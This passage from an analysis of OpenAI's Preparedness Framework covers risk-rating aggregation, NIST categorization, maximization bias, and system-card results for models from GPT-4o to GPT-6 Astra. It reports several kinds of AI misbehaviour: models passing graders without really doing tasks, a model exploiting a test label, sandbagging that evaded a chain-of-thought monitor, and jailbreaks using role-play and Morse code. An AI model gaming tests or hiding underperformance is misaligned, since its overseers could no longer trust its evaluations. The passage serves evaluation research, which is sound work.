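| Low, High, Medium | Medium | High | High | High |

All three models now have the same rating, and only a Critical could raise it, so a model that goes from Low to High in CBRN would keep the same rating. An average would move by half a point when the first model's persuasion level rises from Low to High, and it would still separate that model from the other two. GPT-4o was a mild case of the overall rating's sensitivity to a single category. Its Medium rating rested on text that only marginally crossed the persuasion threshold, and a slightly higher threshold would have made the model Low overall.

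If a threshold is too high, the category will rarely decide the overall rating. The reviewer thought this was true of High cybersecurity. The hypothetical model that lets people of ordinary skill carry out valuable exploits would still be rated Medium, because it needs a modest amount of human help. This mistake is harder to notice than a threshold that is too low. Everyone at the company will see when a low threshold keeps flagging harmless models, but a high one may attract no attention until someone misuses a model that should have crossed it. Corrections will therefore tend to raise thresholds.

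Overstating and understating the risk in individual categories don't balance out in the overall rating. Suppose a model's true level is Medium in all four categories, and in each one, independently, there is a 20% chance that misplaced thresholds make it High and a 20% chance that they make it Low. The overall rating will be High 59% of the time, since one overstated category is enough (1 − 0.8⁴). It will be Low only 0.16% of the time, because all four categories would have to be understated. Better testing won't fix this, since the tests may already be accurate and the thresholds wrong.

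The any-one trigger would also block the release of harmless models if a threshold were too low. But because it doesn't compare categories, OpenAI would only have to show that High persuasion is bad enough to justify withholding a model.

### The high water mark in computer security

US federal agencies have rated their computer systems by a highest-category rule since 2006, using a common scale of harm. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published in 2004 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines that scale. An agency considers what would happen if a system lost confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't see it), integrity (preventing improper changes to it), or availability (keeping it accessible). It rates the impact of each loss as Low if the harm would be "limited," Moderate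 if "serious," and High if "severe or catastrophic."

The definitions behind these words are also the same for all three. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization*, explains that a Moderate impact can include significant financial loss or significant harm to people, but not deaths or life-threatening injuries, which belong under High. Agencies still have to use judgment, but a High for availability is meant to be as serious as a High for confidentiality. OpenAI's beta has no equivalent definitions that apply across its risk categories.

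NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, sets a system's overall impact level at the highest of its three ratings, which NIST calls the high water mark. Radack gives the example of a purchasing system that holds contract information and routine administrative records. The contract information is Moderate for confidentiality and integrity and Low for availability, and the administrative records are Low for all three. The system takes the higher rating for each objective, so its ratings are the same as the contract information's, and under FIPS 200 it is a moderate-impact system overall.

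NIST justifies the high water mark by citing "significant dependencies" among the three objectives, since a failure in one usually affects the others. An intruder who alters a system's password records, for example, can go on to read its files or shut it down. OpenAI acted on single categories for almost the opposite reason, that they might move separately. Both reasons can be sound, because OpenAI's concerns how capabilities grow and NIST's concerns what happens after a breach. But NIST's reason supports giving the whole system strong protection, while OpenAI's mainly supports responding to the category that has moved.

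NIST also lets agencies undo some of the rule's effects. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a NIST publication, assigns a standard set of safeguards to each overall level. It identifies 39 safeguards that serve only availability, 10 that serve only confidentiality and 7 that serve only integrity. If a system is Moderate overall but Low for availability, as in Radack's example, the agency may reduce the availability-only safeguards to the Low standard. A risk assessment must support the change, and protection for security-relevant information must not be weakened.

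The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for national security systems, chose to keep the three ratings separate. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), known as CNSSI 1253, adopts the FIPS 199 ratings but explicitly rejects the high water mark. It explains that three separate values allow more "specificity" in assigning safeguards and reduce the need to adjust them afterward. The previous version, *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), gave the same reasons but used the word "granularity." Three levels for each of three objectives make 27 possible ratings, compared with three under the high water mark. To make use of these ratings, CNSS specifies which objectives each safeguard serves.

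CNSS had a common scale of severity, which OpenAI lacked, and still chose not to use the highest rating as the overall one. Its systems include some of the government's most sensitive, so it is unlikely to have kept the ratings separate in order to weaken protection. Even if OpenAI had shown that High persuasion was as grave as High CBRN, then, a single overall rating might not have been the best choice.

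## How a single category gets its level

To set a category's level, OpenAI's staff run several tests, compare the scores with cut-offs they chose beforehand, and then judge how much weight to give each result. The company has published enough detail to follow that judgment in two cases: GPT-4o's persuasion level, and the biological and chemical level of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

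### Tests and indicative thresholds

In the second version of its framework, OpenAI relies mainly on "scalable evaluations," automated tests it can run on every new model. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level. OpenAI can check the automated results with a "deep dive," such as having experts try to misuse the model or studying how much it helps people in a laboratory.

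The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the scores, along with anything that affects how to read them, and makes a "holistic judgment." It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If no score passes its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below the level and recommend nothing further. OpenAI set no rule for how many scores past their thresholds make a model High.

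OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that failing some of these tests can help rule out a level, but passing them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. This makes sense if a test covers only one of several skills an attacker would need. A model that can't work out why an experiment failed probably can't guide a beginner through making a weapon, but one that can may still lack other necessary skills.

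The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't include the details of the tests. OpenAI publishes those in its system cards, so it can replace a test or move an indicative threshold without revising the policy.

### GPT-4o's persuasion level

The *GPT-4o System Card* describes separate studies of how persuasive GPT-4o's text and voice are. In the text study, participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked with a GPT-4o chatbot about political topics, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it was in 3 of 12 comparisons.

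The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Some listened to a recorded clip and others had a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI measured how much participants' preferences between hypothetical political parties shifted, and asked them again a week later.

| What participants heard | Effect right away | Effect one week later |
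|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip by GPT-4o | 6.08% | -0.72% |
| Audio clip by a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the immediate effect of human conversations, and its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. Most of the effect was gone after a week for both GPT-4o and humans. OpenAI then played participants clips arguing for the other side to limit any lasting influence.

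OpenAI rated voice Low and text marginally Medium, using thresholds it had preregistered. The card doesn't give those thresholds, and the written definitions don't settle the ratings. In the beta, OpenAI defined Low persuasion as about as effective as a low-quality article, and Medium as comparable to typical human writing or conversation. A voice clip with 78% of the effect of a human one could arguably count as comparable. Text that failed to beat professional writers overall might also be Medium, since professionals are a harder standard than typical writing, but the definition doesn't explain why the rating would be marginal.

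The three wins out of twelve are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI didn't specify whether any larger effect counted as a win or only a statistically significant one. If any larger effect counted, and the AI and human material were really equally persuasive, the AI would win about six comparisons by luck, so three would be a poor result. If a win had to be significant, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, luck would produce three or more wins only about 2% of the time. Three wins would then be fairly good evidence that GPT-4o can outdo professionals on some topics or with some audiences. (Both calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, which they may not be.)

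The text result alone gave GPT-4o a Medium rating in persuasion, and therefore overall. Taking the higher result is reasonable for text and voice, since a propagandist can use whichever works better.

In the other categories, OpenAI didn't set the level by the best result. For autonomy, GPT-4o solved 95% of the problems in OpenAI's coding interview for research engineers when it had 100 attempts at each. But it completed none of 100 trials of copying itself and acquiring resources from start to finish, and OpenAI rated it Low. In a few runs it passed the automatic grader without really doing a task, which OpenAI's staff discovered only by reading the records. The Low rating for cybersecurity was easier to assign, because with ten attempts at each of 172 hacking-contest problems, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

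### Astra's biological and chemical level

By 2026, OpenAI was publishing its indicative thresholds and the human scores behind them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a model as High in this category if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for such people is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind that scientists pick up by experience and rarely write down. It therefore used four tests of whether Astra could answer questions about laboratory work and identify what had gone wrong.

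For three of the tests, the indicative threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile score among the experts tested. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score you would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

Astra refused some of the questions because OpenAI had trained it not to help with dangerous biology. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone who bypassed its training might get the answer. OpenAI therefore also calculated an upper bound on what the model could do by counting every refusal as a success. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, left refused questions out of its scores instead. The fifth column below shows OpenAI's results scored by SecureBio's method.

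| Test | Experts | Indicative threshold | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | Consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

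Astra passed three of the four tests by OpenAI's method. How refusals are counted changes only the tacit-knowledge result. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so it needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%. It was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, so it would probably have passed, although the refused questions may have been harder.

Because refusals count as successes, a model that refused every question would score 100%, and better safety training raises the score. OpenAI noted that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and it attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, which would avoid the problem. OpenAI reported results from such a "helpful-only" version in its tests for Critical.

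OpenAI also thought that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench might be saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and was considering retiring both. It had already raised this possibility in the card for the previous model, GPT-5.6, where it reported the same three passes and one failure. The strongest version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench before any adjustment for refusals, nearly the same as Astra. A pass on a saturated test still counts, but the test would give little warning of further progress. Without those two tests, the count would be one pass and one failure.

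Counting tests also treats them as equally informative. The test Astra failed covers errors in well-known, published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures that depend on hands-on experience. If experience is the main obstacle for a novice, TroubleshootingBench should carry more weight. But its threshold comes from only 12 experts, so the scores of two or three people largely determine the 80th percentile.

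All four tests compare the model with experts, but the level depends on what a novice could do with the model's help. Someone might get expert advice and still fail to carry it out. OpenAI acknowledged that further studies of people working in laboratories "may ultimately change this conclusion." It also set the level for the whole category from biological tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore get too low a level.

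The Critical level is much harder to reach. A model must be able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI measured the ability to design something new indirectly, using four tests of whether a model could predict the results of biological experiments, and Astra passed none of them.

| Prediction test | Indicative threshold | Best score, ordinary or helpful-only version |
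|---|---|---|
| Packaging of virus variants | At least 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of changes to a protein | At least 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of viruses into cells | At least 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus and its host's DNA | At most 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary. For the last three tests, which were new, it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and admitted that setting them was difficult. It was also retiring two older tests. On one of them, Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. OpenAI found that some versions of the model from partway through training had used a label left in the test's software to work out how many correct answers each question had. A test with that flaw can't reliably show whether a model has the skill.

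SecureBio's results were mixed too. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, 57.8%, but scored 61.6% on another biology test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and did not need the safeguards for Critical.

### Acting on what a developer cannot rule out

Precautionary classification means treating a model as having reached a level because the developer can't rule it out. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes doing this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model was High in cybersecurity but could not rule it out. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, and took it again in August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical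 cyber capabilities*, before confirming Astra's Critical cybersecurity level in September.

This moves the burden of proof. Suppose the SAG thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has reached High. If the group rates a model High only when it has more likely than not reached that level, this model stays below High. If the group rates a model High unless it is confident that the model hasn't reached that level, the same evidence leads to a High rating.

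The any-one trigger then becomes more sensitive, because every category is more likely to set it off. In the earlier illustration, the tests in each of four categories had a 5% chance of a false crossing and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If precaution raised those figures to 15% and 95%, the results would be:

| | Without precaution | With precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires when no category has crossed | 18.5% | 48% |
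| Trigger fires when one category has crossed | 83% | 97% |
| Dangerous models caught, out of 100 | 83 | 97 |
| False alarms among 900 harmless models | 167 | 430 |

In this example, precaution catches 14 more dangerous models but raises 263 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss does at least 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is much higher than the 2.2 needed to justify the any-one trigger over a two-of-four vote, because that trigger had already caught most of the dangerous models.

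OpenAI's second framework reduced the consequences of false alarms, because OpenAI can release a model that stays High in biology if its safeguards against misuse and theft are strong enough. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as the kind of precaution that is essential with emerging technologies.

It is hard to decide what evidence is enough to rule out a level. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a large amount of computing time to look for weaknesses in widely used, well-defended software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against the standard versions of that software, and OpenAI took this as ruling out Critical in cybersecurity. But if test results are only lower bounds on a model's capability, as OpenAI holds, then taken literally, a model's failure on a test could never rule out a level, and every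 model would have to be rated Critical as a precaution.

OpenAI must therefore mean that it can't rule out a level with enough confidence, and it has to decide how much confidence is enough. In biology, it accepted Astra's failure on all four Critical tests as enough to rule that level out, although one score was 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins," which leaves their size to the company's judgment.

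### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Even if each category's tests are right on average, the highest result will tend to overstate the model's highest true ability, because a category is more likely to rank highest when its tests overestimate the model. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option turns out worse than they expected.

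The effect is easy to calculate if a model is equally capable in all four categories and each measurement has an independent error that follows the standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The expected size of the largest error is

E[max] = ∫ x · 4φ(x)Φ(x)³ dx ≈ 1.03,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. Any of the four categories can have the largest error, hence the 4, and the other three errors must all be smaller, hence Φ(x)³. The highest measurement is therefore about 1.03 standard deviations too high on average, although none of the four measurements is biased. With three categories, as in OpenAI's second framework, the figure is 0.85.

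Measurement error can easily change a level. If the cut-off in each category is one standard deviation above the model's true ability, the model has a 16% chance of falsely crossing each cut-off and a 50% chance of falsely crossing at least one.

For errors of this kind, the bias is largest when the four categories are truly equal. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) puts the bias between zero and the expected maximum of the errors, so it can't exceed 1.03 here, whatever the model's true abilities. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that the bias is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal. If one category's true score is three standard deviations above the others, that category will almost always have the highest measured score, and the bias is less than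 0.03. The maximum is therefore fairly accurate for a model with one outstanding danger, but it tends to overstate the danger of a model that is moderately capable at everything.

Shared errors also reduce the bias. If the errors in each pair of categories have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls from 1.03 to 0.73. If all four errors are identical, it disappears, because no category can then rank highest by luck.

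The same thing can happen inside a category when OpenAI takes the higher of two results, as it did with GPT-4o's text and voice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a formula for two measurements with equal true values and independent normal errors. If their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the bias is

√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2π),

or 0.56 when both are 1. OpenAI's two persuasion studies used different methods and had separate thresholds, so the formula doesn't give the actual error. But since the text result was marginal, a small upward error could have been enough to change the rating of the whole model.

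One remedy is to test the leading category again and use only the new score. The SAG could do this by ordering a deep dive. The new score is unbiased for that category, but the first round may have picked the wrong one, so on average this method gives a score at or below the true maximum. *Sharp Bounds* shows that the shortfall can be as large as the original overstatement could have been. For a safety rule, understating risk is more worrying than overstating it, which is a reason to investigate every category that came close to its threshold as well as the leader.

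### Why every score may be too low

The tests can also miss some of what a model can do. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that others might get more out of the model than its testers did, for example through longer runs or further training. If the tests understate every category by the same amount, the maximum falls by that amount too. This could cancel the upward bias, but only by coincidence.

*Valuing Winners* shows that when the true values are equal, the upward bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many questions halve it. But more questions don't help if the testers use a poor method, because every answer will understate the model's ability in the same way.

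Astra scored about 56% on the 322-question virology test, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If Astra were equally capable in four categories and each score had an error of that size, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. On the tacit-knowledge test, by contrast, counting refusals as failures instead of leaving them out lowers Astra's score by 23 points. OpenAI adjusted for that gap, but it can't adjust for abilities its testers don't know about.

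A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used another AI system to check Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they don't show that it would underperform by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

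## Overall ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and why they ended

Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published overall ratings for seven models under the beta framework, and all seven were Medium. In April 2025 it adopted the second version of the framework, which has no overall rating and no Medium level.

### The published ratings

The first of the seven ratings was in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. The *o1 system card*, from September 2024, rates o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2024) issued another card for the finished o1 that December. The *o3-mini system card* followed in January 2025. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on a tool that searches the web and writes reports, came out in February. Two days later, OpenAI (2025) published the card for GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time.

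OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), from the same period, covers an agent that controls a web browser. Its scorecard gives levels for four categories but no overall rating. The table is probably complete, because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the same releases in its list of models whose results the company had published.

| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy | Overall | Safeguards |
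|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Before |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Before and after |
| o1, December 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Before and after |
| Operator, January 2025 | Low | Low | Medium | Low | None given | Before |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Before |
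| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | After |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | After |

The last column shows whether OpenAI set the levels before or after applying safeguards. For the three o1 models, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gave the same levels at both stages, "to err on the side of caution." OpenAI did not report in any of these cards that safeguards had lowered a level, although lowering a level this way was the main way the beta allowed it to release a more dangerous model.

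Safeguards lowered test scores. OpenAI tested deep research with long questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. A version without the final safety training scored above 20% at every stage, while the released version refused and scored 0% on the physical steps. OpenAI still rated the released version Medium. That was sensible because outside testers had bypassed some of its refusals on other dangerous subjects with role-play, deliberate misspellings and Morse code.

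OpenAI carried over Operator's persuasion and cybersecurity levels from GPT-4o, its underlying model, without running new tests. For autonomy, OpenAI thought a model would need to do well on all three main tasks to act independently in the real world. Operator rented a powerful server in 60% of attempts but never completed either of the other two tasks, so OpenAI rated it Low. Within this category, the weakest results decided the level, which makes sense when an attack needs every skill.

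### What the overall rating left out

OpenAI's overall ratings did not change for more than six months, even though its published levels for individual categories did. During that time, the levels reached Medium for the first time in CBRN (with o1-preview), autonomy (with o3-mini) and cybersecurity (with deep research). The number of categories at Medium rose from one to four, then fell to two with GPT-4.5.

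The finished o1 was rated at or above GPT-4o in every category, o3-mini at or above o1, and deep research at or above o3-mini. Each was also higher than the model before it in at least one category. This ranking doesn't depend on whether persuasion matters more than biology. Any reasonable way of combining the levels should put the four models in that order or leave them tied, and the highest-category rule leaves them tied.

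An average would have separated these models. With Low as 1 and Medium as 2, GPT-4o scores 1.25, o1 scores 1.5, o3-mini scores 1.75 and deep research scores 2. Any numbers that rise from Low to Medium would give the same order, because only those two levels appear in the table and the average rises with the number of Mediums. The usual objection to averaging, that the result depends on the numbers chosen, therefore doesn't apply to this ranking.

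OpenAI could also have broken the ties without using averages. Leximax, a rule from social-choice theory, compares two models by their highest levels, then by their second-highest, and so on until they differ. GPT-4o and o1 tie at Medium on their highest levels, but o1 ranks higher on the second. The worst category would still take priority, since a model with one Critical and three Lows would rank above a model with four Highs. Leximax would be useful for describing progress, but it wouldn't change which models OpenAI could release.

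The overall ratings also didn't show changes within a level. OpenAI rated both o1 and deep research Medium in CBRN. In December 2024, it wrote that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes laboratory skills the model couldn't replace. In February 2025, it wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, a capability that would be rated High.

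OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same overall rating as deep research, although it described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and reported that the model did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. A reader comparing only the overall ratings would have had no reason to be more cautious about one model than the other.

OpenAI published the category levels alongside the overall rating, so readers could still see what had changed. The overall rating also correctly showed that no model had reached High. But every model in the table was rated Medium in persuasion, so the overall rating would have changed only if a model had reached High in any category.

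### How firm the category levels were

The category levels were more informative than the overall rating, but some depended heavily on how OpenAI ran the tests. For cybersecurity, it gave the other models hacking-contest problems like those it had given GPT-4o. The table shows the share of problems each model solved within 10 attempts for GPT-4o and 12 for the others.

| Model | High-school problems | College problems | Professional problems | Level |
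|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1-preview, September 2024 results | 43% | 0% | 7% | Low |
| o1-preview, December 2024 results | 50% | 25% | 16% | Low |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| Deep research, without web access | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, with web access | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |

OpenAI's reported score for o1-preview on college problems rose from 0% to 25% in three months. OpenAI attributed the differences from its earlier results to updated testing methods. It also slightly revised the problem set over time, so small differences between rows mean little. Deep research's lead over the other models is much too large for these revisions to explain.

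Deep research's results with web access are less reliable because it sometimes found published solutions to the problems. On single attempts with web access, it solved 56.8% of the college problems, but only 39% once OpenAI excluded attempts in which it had found hints or answers. After that correction, web access made no clear difference. The model also passed OpenAI's Medium threshold without web access, so the Medium level doesn't depend on the inflated results.

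Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote the review *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, raised a more basic objection to the o1 results. He argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the data did not reflect the model OpenAI released. He also found o1's scores on many of the tests implausibly poor and would not take them seriously as assessments. OpenAI had disclosed in the system card that it tested a "near-final" version and that the released model's exact scores might differ. It explained o1's weak cybersecurity results by noting that o1-preview was better at following instructions.

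If Mowshowitz was right, o1's Low ratings in cybersecurity and autonomy may have been too low. Its overall rating would still have been Medium unless better testing had put some category at High. Because the overall rating reflected only the highest category, it conveyed little, but errors between Low and Medium were also fairly unlikely to change it.

### Whether a rating ever changed a release

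None of the seven ratings could have blocked a release, because the beta allowed the release of models rated Medium. In the second version, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models had so far not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. If so, the company could have released all of them under the beta without relying on safeguards to lower their risk ratings.

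A 2024 commentary on the GPT-4o card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, said that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and that the High ones were alarmingly high. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium the following year, saying that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work.

That explanation fits the release decisions better than it fits the system cards. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its safeguards, focusing on CBRN and persuasion because both had recently risen to Medium. It filtered sensitive CBRN material out of the training data, developed new refusal policies for CBRN, and trained the model to refuse more political persuasion tasks. After deep research reached Medium in all four categories, OpenAI listed further work, including trying to disrupt high-priority hackers and studying how a model might copy itself out of the company's control.

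The beta didn't require any of this work at Medium, so the levels may have influenced what staff worked on without having a formal role. Only the category levels could guide this work, though. Staff knew to filter biological material because CBRN had reached Medium, and they couldn't have worked out what to filter from an overall rating of Medium. OpenAI didn't follow the category levels strictly, since it also set up dedicated monitoring of cybersecurity tasks for GPT-4.5, which was rated Low in that category.

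The closest thing to an exception is deep research. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT but did not at first offer it through its API, which lets outside developers build models into their own software. A paper from the company seemed to connect that decision to its research on persuasion. TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet* reports that OpenAI then said the wording was incorrect and the two matters were separate, and revised the paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that the company later made deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini available to developers. The overall rating would not explain the delay even if persuasion did, because OpenAI had already offered other Medium-rated models through the API.

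### The ratings without persuasion

Persuasion is the only category that was rated Medium for all seven models, so the overall rating always equaled the persuasion level. The table shows what the overall ratings would have been without persuasion, using the highest of the remaining three levels. It also shows them without CBRN, which had the next most Medium ratings.

| Model | Published | Without persuasion | Without CBRN | Without either |
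|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If persuasion is removed from the ratings, only GPT-4o falls to Low. The other six models stay at Medium because of CBRN. (Operator would also have been Low without persuasion, if OpenAI had given it an overall rating.) If CBRN is removed as well, five of the seven ratings fall, while o3-mini and deep research stay at Medium because of autonomy.

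Without GPT-4o's marginal Medium in persuasion, the published overall rating would have risen from Low to Medium a month later, with o1-preview, and readers would have seen the first Medium in CBRN reflected in that change.

By February 2025, OpenAI had doubts about what its persuasion tests measured. In one test, people rated how convincing arguments were, some by models and some by members of r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. A randomly chosen argument from any of the models, including deep research, had roughly an 80–90% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. But in a game that required tricking another model into saying a code word, deep research won 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o and far less often than o3-mini, which won 62%.

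OpenAI also noted that deep research was slow, expensive and wordy, so anyone running a mass persuasion campaign would probably choose another model. It still rated the model Medium, and said it was reconsidering its approach. It wanted to account for how people personalize and distribute persuasive content, and for the effects of repeated exposure, which a test of single arguments doesn't capture.

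### What version 2 put in their place

The second version, dated April 15, 2025, tracks three categories and has two levels. OpenAI defines High as a capability that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical as one that creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
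| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

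Some thresholds changed along with the categories. Under the beta, a model could reach High in CBRN by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Under the second version, a new threat counts only if it is highly dangerous, in which case the model is rated Critical. A model that helped an expert create a less dangerous new threat would have been High under the beta but might not reach any level now.

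OpenAI split the old autonomy category and made self-improvement a tracked category of its own. The ability to act for long periods without direction and the ability to survive and spread became "research categories," which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, on the grounds that much of the necessary information is classified and that builders face large physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material. It also observed that nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones.

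The new version also separates what a model can do from how well its safeguards work. The beta repeated the capability tests with safeguards on, which OpenAI now calls a "flawed approach." Deep research shows the problem, since a model that refuses every question will score zero even if an attacker can easily get around the refusals. Safeguards no longer change a model's capability level. Staff instead write a separate Safeguards Report on the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The SAG then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, adding stronger ones, or changing the conditions of release.

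The new framework never combines the three categories into one rating. Its phrase "overall risk of severe harm" refers to the risk to the world if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, not to a model's rating. The list of twelve main changes at the end leaves out the removal of the overall rating, so OpenAI gave no separate reason for it. The reason it gave for removing Low and Medium applies here too, because every overall rating it had published was Medium, so the overall rating could not have affected a decision.

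The new framework has a better basis for an overall rating than the old one did, because its general definitions of High and Critical apply to all three categories. This brings the levels closer to a common scale, but the same level still means different things in different categories. High in self-improvement mainly indicates that research may be starting to speed up and that OpenAI needs to have defenses ready, whereas High in biology means that weapons attacks have become more likely.

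OpenAI first applied the new version to o3 and o4-mini. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. Each model's highest level was therefore below High, so the highest-category rule survives in a sense, but as a statement instead of a grade. That statement is less informative than the old scorecard. In February, OpenAI had rated deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, Medium in four categories, but in April it reported only that o3 was below High in the three categories of the new version.

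### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet them, but did not say which ones it fails. The third column below is therefore an assessment of how persuasion might fare against them, not OpenAI's reasoning.

| Criterion | Meaning | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a way for advanced AI to lead to the severe harm | Arguably, through elections or civil conflict |
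| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, given OpenAI's own reservations |
| Severe | It could kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Possibly, but only through many other people's decisions |
| Net new | The harm wasn't possible with 2021 tools at the same scale or cost, or for the same people | Probably, since a model can write for millions of people very cheaply |
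| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Usually not |

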